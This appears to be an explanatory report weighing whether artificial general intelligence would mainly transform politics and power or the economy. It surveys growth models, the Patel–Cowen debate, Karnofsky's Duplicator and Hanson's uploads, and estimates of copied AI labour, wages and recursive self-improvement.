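# Would artificial general intelligence mainly transform politics and power, or the economy?

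## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can do every task a human can do. Several large companies intend to build it, and writers disagree about what would change most if they succeeded. Many people in the AI industry think it would be the economy. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 per cent or more. The American economy now grows by about 2 per cent a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. Other writers are more concerned with power. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay, warns that once machines do all the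 work, states and companies will have no incentive to care about ordinary people. Ian Goldin, in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), expects AI to bring little broad growth but more inequality and geopolitical tension.

### What counts as AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Gubrud was writing about international security and wanted a name for systems that people could use in "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The term therefore covered both economic and military uses from the start. Later definitions lean towards the economy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists several in its short survey *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*.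 OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Two others set economic thresholds, one of 100 billion dollars in profit and the other of 10 per cent annual growth in world output. The growth definition can't help answer this report's question, because if nothing counts as AGI until growth reaches 10 per cent, AGI transforms the economy by definition.

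Definitions by ability avoid that problem, but they differ over which abilities count. *Taking AGI Literally*, by the economist Tom Cunningham, includes everything any human can do, with physical tasks done through a robot, which is AGI in the full sense. Other definitions leave out physical work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at human level, and METR defines it as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert's standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and leaves progress in robotics aside.

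AGI that works only through a computer could directly do perhaps a third to a half of paid work, and the rest would have to wait for robots. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to sort the job tasks in the US government's database of occupations. It found that people could do about 34 per cent of the tasks from home with a computer, but that all five of the most important tasks were remote in only about 13 per cent of occupations. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that 37 per cent of American jobs, accounting for 46 per cent of wages, could be done from home. The limits of computer-only AGI matter for politics too, because a government could use it to read every message its citizens send but would still need human police officers to arrest them.

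### Labour that owners can copy

Nearly every strong claim about AGI, economic or political, rests on the premise that an additional AI worker costs much less to produce than an additional human one. Each human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, whereas a developer trains an AI model once and then runs as many copies as the available chips allow. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the growth debate, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list this among the main ways AI workers would differ from human ones. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can carry the original's memory as well as its code, so it starts with everything the original learned on the job. An owner could train one specialist, run a hundred thousand copies of it during a busy month, and switch them off afterwards. Copied labour is a convenient name for this kind of work.

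The arithmetic is short. Let T be the cost of training the model, N the number of copies, and c the cost of running one copy for a year, mostly chips and electricity. All the copies together cost T + Nc in the first year, so each one costs

T/N + c

In an invented example, training a system costs 10 billion dollars and running each copy costs 5,000 dollars a year. If the owner runs 10 million copies, the training cost comes to 1,000 dollars a copy, so each copy costs 6,000 dollars in its first year. With 100 million copies, the training share drops to 100 dollars and the total to 5,100. Past a certain scale, skill is almost free, and the owner pays mostly for hardware and power. Training people doesn't get cheaper in this way, because each new surgeon costs as much to train as the last one did.

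We can estimate c and N only roughly. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares an hour of debugging by a software engineer, which costs 50 to 100 dollars, with the same task done by GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, which costs 1 to 10 dollars. For N, Epoch AI estimated how much text OpenAI's hardware could generate in a day and divided it by the amount equivalent to a day of human work. Measuring that human day by the speed of thought gave 80 million workers. Measuring it by how much text GPT-5 needed to finish tasks that take programmers a known time gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined guess was 7 million, but its range, from 400,000 to around 300 million, is too wide for anyone to rely on it. These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so they were not substitutes for 7 million employees.

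Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work has been falling by a factor of at least four a year. But they caution that more capable models may need much more computing power, which would push c back up. In practice, a company also has to pay T repeatedly, because to keep its customers it must train a new model when a rival's gets better.

Economists express the premise in a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual one is Y = A F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is human labour and A is the level of technology. Capital is an accumulable factor, which means people can make more of it by investing. So far they have not been able to do that with workers. In Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the formula under AGI becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is the work of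 machines. The argument depends on the plus sign, which makes an hour of machine work a perfect replacement for an hour of human work. Korinek assumes that robots soon follow the cognitive systems, which makes this AGI in the full sense. How much faster output would then grow depends on the rest of the model.

The same cost structure also affects politics. Few organisations can pay a very large T, and those that do can direct millions of AI workers who don't quit, strike or vote. On the commercial side, *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how high development costs and cheap replication can give the firm with the best system a growing advantage over its rivals. Cheap labour and concentrated control both follow from T/N + c, which is one reason the two camps so often start from the same facts.

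### Economic effects, political effects and the overlap

Economic effects are changes in output, wages, prices and ownership. The standard measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth usually means the yearly rise in GDP after correcting for inflation. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, one growing at 10 per cent in about seven, and one growing at 30 per cent in less than three. In this debate, explosive growth means roughly ten times today's rate, so 20 to 30 per cent a year or more.

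GDP doesn't measure who gets the money. Economists use the labour share for that, which is the part of national income that goes to human workers. It is about two thirds in the textbook model that Cunningham uses. Output could double while the labour share collapsed, which would leave most people poorer.

The size of the economic effect also depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share of spending and can limit output however cheap everything else gets. Epoch AI illustrates the two possibilities with farming and textiles. Machines made food cheap, but people did not want unlimited amounts of it, and American farming shrank to 1 or 2 per cent of GDP. In industrial Britain, the textile industry expanded as machines made cloth cheap. Much of the debate among growth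 economists is about which of these patterns automated office work would follow.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads across the whole economy and keeps improving for decades. Its diffusion, meaning its spread from first use to general use, takes time because firms have to reorganise around it. AGI might be another such technology. Genewein and colleagues allow for a future in which AGI arrives slowly enough for societies to adapt and has profound effects, but none larger than those of the internet or smartphones. In that case, neither the economy nor politics would change in the way the boldest writers expect.

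Political effects are changes in who decides and who can coerce whom, such as a parliament losing control of its army or a state gaining the means to dictate terms to its neighbours. The political effect that worries people most is power concentration, a large rise in the share of decisions that a small group can make without anyone else's consent. Much of the argument for expecting it depends on leverage, the influence that people have over rulers and employers who need their work, taxes, obedience or military service.

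The two lists overlap, since wealth buys power and power redirects wealth. In a Japanese interview, Toyo Keizai's *スティグリッツ教授が説く2027年の課題*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz describes a cycle in which large technology firms turn market power into money, use the money to buy political influence, and use that influence to secure their market power. Economic hardship can also affect politics. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that just over 30 per cent of German workers were unemployed in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Politics can shape the economy in turn. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* points out that if labour no longer underpins production, who gets the output becomes a political choice. In some societies, the distinction between economic and political power hardly existed. Before the Industrial Revolution, as *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human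 Disempowerment* (2024) notes, a small landowning class typically held almost all the capital and also controlled politics.

Keeping the lists separate is still useful. A company that doubles its share of national income has gained economically, but the claim that it can then block a law needs its own evidence.

### Four meanings of "mainly"

Saying that AGI would "mainly" transform either politics and power or the economy could mean that the change there would be larger, come earlier, be harder to reverse, or cause the change in the other. People often switch between these meanings.

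In an invented country, copied AI labour takes over the tax office, the police files and most clerical work in the first two years of AGI. Clerks' pay falls by a third and GDP barely moves. In the third year the government, which no longer has to fear a strike by its own officials, cancels an election and gets away with it. From the fourth year to the twentieth, output grows by 15 per cent a year, becoming more than ten times as large. A trade war then cuts output in half. Five years later, the economy has recovered but the country has still not held an election.

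Was the change mainly economic? The tenfold rise in output is the larger one, at least for anyone who measures in money. But the election disappeared before the boom began, and it was the vote, not the output, that never came back. As for the cause, that was economic: cheap clerical work freed the government from its dependence on clerks. "Larger" and "cause" favour the economy, "earlier" and "harder to reverse" favour politics. (A cause does have to come first, but here a small economic change set off the political one long before the big economic change arrived.)

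Writers on this question disagree along the same lines, often without noticing. Cunningham treats political structures as largely the result of economic ones. That is a claim about cause, and a reader could accept it and still think the political effects are more serious. The economic effects may also arrive at different times. Imas, summarising Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, expects AI to show up in wages before it shows up in employment or market structure, so someone tracking pay would date the transformation earlier than someone tracking job numbers.

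*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* most clearly separates the size of a change from its permanence. It grants that AGI could end material want, even if the rich gave away very little. If American billionaires gave just 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double sixteen times for the gift to equal 500,000 dollars for every person on Earth, which would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months. The essay is therefore not worried about material comfort. A reply posted under it says that avoiding social stasis and lock-in would matter even if every material need were met. Someone who holds that view can accept even the highest growth forecasts and still think that AGI would mainly transform politics.

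"Larger" is the weakest of the four, because a tenfold rise in income and the loss of a vote can't be measured in the same unit. Evidence can at least bear on the other three.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Thought experiments about copied workers can show what follows from the premise, but not whether it will come true. Growth models show which assumptions produce a boom. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews these models and calls the paths they give for output "radically assumption-sensitive". Models of political power trace what rulers and ruled could each gain or refuse once the other side needs them less. History shows what changed first after earlier inventions, though none of those inventions could replace a worker at every task. The record of present AI systems can show which changes have already begun, but these systems may be a poor guide to full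 AGI. Forecasts show what informed people expect and how firmly they hold to it. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they started from different beliefs.

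## Thought experiments: would copied workers just be more people?

Some sceptics think AGI would add little because general intelligence is already plentiful. They argue that when the world had about 7.7 billion people, each had a mind capable of most intellectual tasks, and most could be hired for under two dollars an hour. Yet hardly anyone proposes to improve the future by greatly raising the birth rate. If 70 billion people would not achieve much more than 7 billion, the sceptics ask why artificial minds would do better. They also ask why hundreds of millions of people with healthy brains can't find work if thinking is so valuable.

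One could reply that a few dozen copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would matter more than millions of average people. The sceptics answer that very high intelligence scores are a poor guide to great achievement, and that science is limited mostly by tools and time. People in the Bronze Age failed to make steel because they lacked a hot enough furnace, not because they lacked intelligence. Without Max Planck, someone else would have worked out quantum theory a few years later, and Planck himself could not have done it if he had been born in the Stone Age. A superhuman machine would still have to wait for factories to build its instruments, and someone would have to agree to pay for them.

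Their critics concede that extra brains don't add output in proportion, and that something physical eventually limits the pace. But they argue that an artificial mind could be cleverer than a human one, and that even if it wasn't, being faster, cheaper or better at teamwork would each be enough to make it powerful. They compare intelligence to the speed of an aircraft. Flying speed only partly determines how long it takes to cross the Atlantic, since passengers also have to board and unload, but aeroplanes still made the journey far shorter.

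The two-dollar wage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it usually pays for a person's time without a surgeon's or an engineer's training. The software engineer in Epoch AI's comparison costs 50 to 100 dollars an hour, and nobody would pay the difference if employers needed only general intelligence. Some of that gap comes from borders and location, but some comes from skill, which copies would already have.

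The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develops the point about teamwork in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks the larger advantages of AGI are collective, though most people picture a very smart assistant who is available day and night. Owners could copy AI workers, merge them, or distil them by training smaller, cheaper models to imitate them. Firms today grow only as fast as they can hire and train people, and a firm staffed by AI would not have that limit.

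### Patel and Cowen on a billion extra workers

*The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Patel's argument admiringly. But Cowen does not believe in explosive growth, and the two had already argued about it in *Tyler Cowen*, Patel's interview with him recorded at a conference in 2024. Cowen estimated that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Over 30 to 40 years, that would make an economy roughly a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been. He called this an enormous difference that people would hardly notice in any given year.

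Patel tried to persuade Cowen by setting AI aside and asking what would happen if the world's labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen expected energy use to double over time, but he wasn't sure that the growth rate would noticeably change. Patel had also asked about adding a billion or ten billion people who were among the smartest and most conscientious. Cowen replied that extra amounts of almost any input bring diminishing returns.

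Some of their disagreement may be about what "growth" means. Doubling the labour force once could make the economy much larger, after which it would grow at its old rate, and this would fit Cowen's guess about energy. But a single doubling is a poor model of copied labour, because the copies' owners could double them again the next year.

Cowen answers mainly that other inputs would limit output. If an economy has five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more tightly and further intelligence is worth less. Those four become bottlenecks, meaning they stay scarce and hold back output however cheap everything else gets. His example was clean water, which most of sub-Saharan Africa still can't rely on even though the knowledge of how to supply it is not scarce. He expects the bottlenecks for AI to include law, energy supply and public opposition.

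Cowen also thinks population is a bad predictor of what a society achieves. He said the quality of the best people and institutions matters more, and gave the example of Renaissance Florence, which by his figure had about 60,000 people and produced art we still value. Patel then asked whether today's economy could exist with a tenth of the population. Cowen said no, because shrinking an organisation can destroy it, even though growing it doesn't multiply what it achieves. His point about shrinking is reasonable, but we can't infer from it how rich the world would be if its population had never exceeded 800 million.

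Florence is a doubtful example for Cowen's side, because if the best people matter most, a technology that copies them ought to matter a great deal. Patel made roughly this argument with numbers, saying that if one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 of them, and AI could supply a thousand times more. Cowen answered that intelligence has surprisingly little effect on wages. He said that very successful people combine eight or nine strengths with a lot of determination, and that this combination is scarce. But a copy of a successful worker would have the whole combination, so this argument counts against AI that is merely intelligent and has much less force against AGI, which by definition can do everything those people do.

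His argument about other inputs holds despite this. Patel suggested that every barbershop and restaurant could have a thousand times as many workers. That would require AGI in the full sense, with robots, and the barbershops would still need customers and floor space.

### The Duplicator and the uploads

Holden Karnofsky reaches the opposite conclusion from Cowen by considering people before computers. *The Duplicator* (2021) borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in, and two identical adults with the same memories walk out. Karnofsky assumes that the number of copies is unlimited but that each one costs something to make.

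He first describes copying people whose time is scarce. Copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would make. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could pursue the experiments she has no time for and take up physics as well. But the explosion comes from a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. In his example, two people start with two units of food between them. Each has an idea that doubles production, which gives eight units and soon eight people. Each of those eight then has an idea that raises production by half, and output rises from eight units to 205.

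The acceleration is easier to see in a slower version. A hundred people produce 100 units and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 per cent. Every 10 units of output is enough to create one more duplicate. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, for a total of 115.5, which is growth of 15.5 per cent. If the number of ideas stays proportional to the number of people, growth rises to about 16.6 per cent the next year and nearly 18 per cent the year after. Karnofsky's spreadsheet eventually produced numbers too large for the software. When he had the population grow at a steady rate instead, the spreadsheet ran for about a thousand simulated years without this problem.

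According to Karnofsky, this loop operated for most of history but broke when people became richer and began having fewer children. Extra output then stopped producing extra people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would let extra output produce extra people again, and an economy that now doubles every few decades might double every year or month. Karnofsky acknowledges that researchers dispute whether past growth really followed this pattern. He also notes that new ideas may become harder to find, in which case progress would speed up only if the population grew faster than the difficulty did.

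Cowen would presumably object that the example contains people, ideas and food but no land, power stations or regulators. Karnofsky accepts that matter and energy eventually set a limit, but he puts it very far away, at the scale of the galaxy. So they disagree less about how much an extra mind contributes than about how soon something else runs short.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a brain and run it on a computer before anyone can design human-level AI. The resulting upload acts as the original person would. He considers an upload who works as a contract lawyer and keeps copying herself as long as each copy could repay the loan for its own hardware and still have a life worth living on a lawyer's wage. Even if only a few uploads think like this, the wage for contract law soon falls to about the lowest that any of them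 will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones are out of work, and a large share of the new ones are copies of the same woman.

Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell, so that owners of shares and property could get richer without working, unlike people who had only their labour. His reason, in a passage that Econlib (2009) quoted, was that wages have risen because economies grew faster than anyone could produce well-trained people. He later told Gizmodo that each job's wage would fall to the cost of a copy (T/N + c in the earlier formula), plus a little extra to attract competitors.

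Hanson doesn't expect every big invention to transform growth. In a mailing list message titled *Robin Hanson*, Finney (2004) quoted another of Hanson's essays, which concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. He expected some delay with uploads too, since people learn most jobs by working with colleagues and only partly from books.

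### Where copies and people differ

Patel treats an AI worker as one more person when asking about a doubled labour force. That comparison holds better for some properties of the copies than for others.

Hanson's uploads need no childhood or schooling, so they can work as soon as they are copied. Their number can grow as fast as factories can make the hardware and someone can pay for it. Copying therefore adds workers much faster than births do, and faster even than immigration. The supply is still limited, because copies need chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

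The copies also share the same training. This makes the best worker's skill available everywhere, but it is also the main reason a billion copies might be worth less than a billion people. Some people notice what others miss, while copies all share the original's blind spots. Hanson thought that large families of copies might do worse in creative trades for this reason, though he saw an advantage in fields such as contract law, where clients value a standard product with a known reputation.

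Copies can run at any hour, which is a useful but limited gain. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that never stops works the hours of about four people. That increase happens only once and, unlike copying, doesn't feed back into faster growth.

An owner can also pause copies until they are needed again. When a company lays off a thousand people, they still have to eat and pay rent, and they may be angry. A thousand paused copies need only storage, and their chips are free for other work the same day. An owner could use the same hardware to run lawyers in the morning and engineers in the afternoon, and no human workforce can change its skills that quickly.

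The analogy is weakest on ownership. A billion immigrants would earn wages, spend them, bargain for more and in many countries eventually vote. Under Karnofsky's and Hanson's assumptions, the copies would be much like those immigrants because they are people. Hanson's uploads earn wages and take out loans, and they fear pirates who might steal a copy and force millions of its duplicates to work as slaves. AI systems, by contrast, currently belong to companies, which keep whatever the systems earn. That makes copied labour more like capital than like population, at least in the national accounts. Patel has since written about capital in an essay with Philip Trammell, which Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* discusses. The essay begins from Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

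### Workers who cannot refuse

Patel and Cowen did not discuss what this would mean for political power, so what follows is an inference from the comparison. Suppose Cowen is right and AI adds only half a percentage point a year to growth. The new workers would still be unable to strike, vote, desert or refuse an order unless someone designed or allowed them to. A government that hired a million more human officials would depend on a million more people, any of whom might leak a document or stay at home on the day of a coup. If it used a million AI copies instead, it could do the same work while depending on fewer people than before. People could therefore lose much of their political leverage even if GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

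Karnofsky and Hanson each come close to this. Karnofsky suggests that copies of the American president could meet any voter who wanted an interview and study every major issue. It is easy to imagine them also running government departments, where a president today has to rely on officials with views of their own. He also mentions a possible "dystopian race" in which people copy themselves as often as they can to take over the population. Hanson observes that "one man, one vote" might need changing, and it is easy to see why, since a rich candidate could manufacture a majority if copies could vote.

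Hanson nonetheless saw "no clear military implications" in uploads, apart from the dangers of a sudden transition. He thought an upload soldier with a backup was mainly a cheaper soldier. That may be right for uploads, since a scanned person can still be horrified by an order. It is less convincing for AI trained from the start to do as its operator asks, because such an AI would be more obedient as well as cheaper.

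But being a copy doesn't make a worker obedient. Hanson advised against treating uploads as property because slaves and other segregated groups have often rebelled. He added in a note that the same applies to AI capable of wanting to revolt. Developers might also train their systems to refuse unlawful orders, which could make the copies harder to misuse than human officials. The argument therefore depends heavily on the condition "unless someone had built them to", and we can't learn from a thought experiment what developers will build.

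The same properties also raise output, so none of this shows by itself that AGI would matter more for politics than for the economy. A worker who never strikes, needs no separate training and costs almost nothing while paused is very valuable to a ruler and, for the same reasons, to a factory owner. Anyone who predicts a political upheaval from those properties has to explain why they would not produce an economic one too.

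Cowen's bottlenecks offer one possible explanation. A new drug has to go through clinical trials even if the chemists who designed it never slept, whereas a police force that wants to read a million letters can begin as soon as it has the software. If governing people involves fewer bottlenecks than producing goods, the political change could come first and affect people's lives more. Whether it does involve fewer depends on how ministries, armies and factories work, which we can't learn by imagining copies. The political change also affects one of Cowen's premises. When Patel asked him to name the bottlenecks, he gestured at the audience and said "Humans", meaning people who would resist a world they had not chosen. People can keep slowing AI down this way only while governments and companies still have to listen to them.

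## Growth models in which labour can be copied

Economists often give the production function Y = A F(K, L) a specific form:

Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

The exponents on capital (K) and labour (L) match the shares of income that usually go to owners and workers. If the number of workers alone doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If capital alone doubles, the factor is only 1.26. If both double, output doubles. Cowen is therefore right that adding only workers brings diminishing returns, but returns don't diminish if machines and buildings increase in the same proportion.

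### When investment can buy workers

Suppose people save and invest a share s of output each year, and a share d of the existing capital wears out. Capital then grows each year by

s(Y/K) − d

In today's economy, investment alone can't keep growth going. Each new machine has fewer workers to run it, so yearly output per dollar of capital (Y/K) falls until investment only replaces what wears out. After that, output per person rises only when technology improves.

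Copied labour removes this limit, because investors can buy workers as well as machines. Suppose K now includes AI workers, and investors always split their money between workers and machines in the same proportions. Doubling K then doubles both inputs and output, so Y/K stays constant. The economy keeps growing at s(Y/K) − d even if nobody invents anything. With s at 0.3 and d at 0.05, growth is 5 per cent a year when Y/K is 1/3 and 25 per cent when it is 1. The growth rate therefore depends on how quickly a dollar of capital produces a dollar of output, which takes three years in the slower economy and one year in the faster one.

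That speed depends heavily on p, the price of setting up an AI worker, including its chips, its power supply and, for physical jobs, a robot. Because labour has an exponent of 2/3, Y/K changes in proportion to p^(−2/3). Raising Y/K from 1/3 to 1 therefore requires p to fall by a factor of 3^(3/2), or about five. That would raise growth from the rate of a good year in a developing country to an explosive rate.

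Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides history by which inputs people could increase. Before industry, land was scarce, and people multiplied until they earned barely enough to live on. Industrial societies could build machines much faster than they could raise workers, so workers became the scarce input and their earnings rose to about twenty times subsistence. AGI would end that scarcity, and Korinek sees no reason for labour to keep its special position.

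### How cheap the copies would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to find the critical price in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They set the bar at growth of 30 per cent a year and gave labour an exponent of 0.7. In their model, growth clears the bar if an AI worker costs no more than

s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

With a saving rate of 20 per cent, explosive growth is possible only if the computing needed to match a human brain costs no more than about 15,000 dollars. Dividing a guess at how much computing a brain does by how much computing a dollar bought in 2023 gives an estimated price of about the same amount, so explosive growth was just within reach at 2023 prices.

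Erdil and Besiroglu had ignored wear, however. If equipment lost 30 per cent of its value a year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40 per cent, which some East Asian countries have managed. The price, p, also left out robots. They say an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around 100,000 dollars, and adding one to each AI worker would raise p to 115,000. By their formula, people would then have to save 83 per cent of what they produced. They expected robots to get cheaper as factories made more of them, and the case for explosive growth in physical work depends on that fall in price.

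Cunningham starts from the number of AI workers rather than their price. He assumes 100 million AI systems, each able to replace a person, including in physical work, and has their number double every year. The starting number comes from a forecast of how many AI chips will exist in 2030, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. He writes that doubling labour would raise GDP by a third each year, but his formula gives 59 per cent. Capital would soon grow too, and he expects GDP eventually to roughly double every year until land, energy or minerals run short.

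Growth would be slower than that in the first few years. Cunningham supposes that all the AI workers are in the United States, which has a labour force of about 165 million. Going from 100 million AI workers to 200 million would raise the total workforce from 265 million to 365 million, and output by about 24 per cent. The total workforce comes close to doubling each year only when AI workers far outnumber people.

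Paying for the copies is a harder problem. For an economy that saves 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year to double annually, yearly output would have to be 3.5 times the capital stock. Equipment would therefore have to produce output worth its own cost in about fifteen weeks. The stock of chips can double every year while chips are a small part of the economy, because investors can move money from other uses. Once chips are most of the economy, investors have little left to move, and the doubling can continue only if AI workers become extremely cheap.

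Cunningham also counts one chip as one worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures support this. They put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, slightly fewer than an H100 performs in normal use. But Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for the brain. At the top of that range, 100 million chips would do the work of about 160,000 people.

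Cunningham considers the objection that businesses would take 20 years to adopt the technology. In reply, he supposes that actual output closes half the gap to potential output every 20 years, or about 3.5 per cent of it each year. Potential output doubles every year, so after five years it is 32 times the starting level, and 3.5 per cent of the gap is more than the whole original economy's output. Actual output nearly triples in those five years. This reply works if the amount firms adopt each year grows with the gap. If they instead adopted each generation of AI 20 years after it appeared, the boom would be delayed by 20 years.

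He answers the objection about bottleneck tasks by defining AGI so that machines don't qualify if some task still needs a human. This is fair, but critics such as Moll and Imas, who expect those tasks to limit growth, can accept this definition and conclude that AGI in his sense is a long way off.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries a wide range of costs and compares two scenarios from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people, so the number of human workers and researchers limits growth. In Agent World, AI agents can fully replace people in ordinary production and in research, and each agent does the work of one to ten people. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different settings.

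Tool World grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year, against 1.8 per cent for an economy without AI. Agent World averaged 5.8 per cent, with a median of 4.6. Its GDP in 2045 was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs account for much of that difference. If both economies grew at their median rates for 20 years, Agent World's would be only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2 per cent of the runs, Agent World's economy ended slightly smaller than Tool World's.

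Most runs in Agent World fall well short of explosive growth, even though Sytsma treats AI agents as perfect replacements for people. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support, which varies a thousandfold between runs, and the share of GDP the country invests in computing, which varies from 0.3 to 10 per cent. These are close to p and s above. Sytsma and Cunningham agree that AI could fully replace labour, but their growth rates differ so much largely because they assume different numbers of copies.

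### Who earns the income

Restrepo models what would happen to pay under AGI. He takes AGI to mean that computers could do every kind of work people do, including physical work, with a finite though possibly very large amount of computing power. He allows that replacing a good therapist might take an enormous amount, but he doubts that people would refuse the best treatment in the world because it lacked a human touch.

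He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, and his examples include science, policing, national security, and producing food and energy. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue even if the amount of it stays fixed. Here he suggests crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps the work of academic economists.

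Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing, so any bottleneck task left entirely to people would hold back everything else. People therefore don't specialise in certain bottleneck tasks the way countries specialise in trade. Some supplementary work may stay human because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

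Once computers can expand all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo takes the growth rate of computing power as given, so his model can't be used to predict whether AGI would bring explosive growth. It is more informative about wages, which can't exceed the cost of having a computer do the same work. If replacing an accountant takes 20,000 dollars' worth of computing a year, an accountant can earn at most 20,000 dollars a year, however rich the economy becomes. Output keeps growing while wages stay under a fixed ceiling, so the labour share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

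Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, though some people could lose a great deal. He imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and keep producing as before. They would earn their old wages there, so in an efficient market they must be able to earn at least as much outside. The proof requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that income from land and other scarce inputs would then rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many workers own no land, so they could still be worse off.

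How suddenly people lose pay depends on what is scarce during the transition. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and people have time to move to others. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting only for better software, pay for a skill can collapse as soon as the software arrives. Restrepo's model doesn't predict which would happen, but the second seems much more likely to cause political trouble before people feel any richer from growth.

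### AI that does research

In the calculations so far, growth has come mainly from adding workers and machines. AI could also improve technology, which would raise A in the formula. Erdil and Besiroglu model Karnofsky's loop with AI researchers in place of duplicated people, and assume that each new idea is harder to find than the last. Using an existing estimate of how fast ideas become harder to find, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only about 60 per cent.

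Restrepo adds AI scientists to his model too, but gets faster growth without an explosion. If g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, output grows at

g(1 + 1/β)

With g at 10 per cent and β at 2, that is a constant 15 per cent a year. The two results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that extra output can pay for more researchers, while Restrepo keeps the growth of computing power fixed. Whether growth could keep accelerating therefore depends on how quickly people could turn higher income into more chip factories and power stations.

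A smaller version of the loop may already exist inside AI companies, where AI helps researchers to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises, which they put at about 1
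- how much research effort rises when the AI becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well
- how much more capable the AI becomes when its algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5

The product has to exceed 1, so the middle quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures capability by combining results from many tests, would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

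For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025, when the effect on productivity was close to zero, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold, and the researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

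So the loop is probably too weak at present to keep accelerating by itself. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which each new model seems to have helped more than the one before, so the figure for the latest models may be higher. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the first of the three quantities is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent. Two of the nine economists, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

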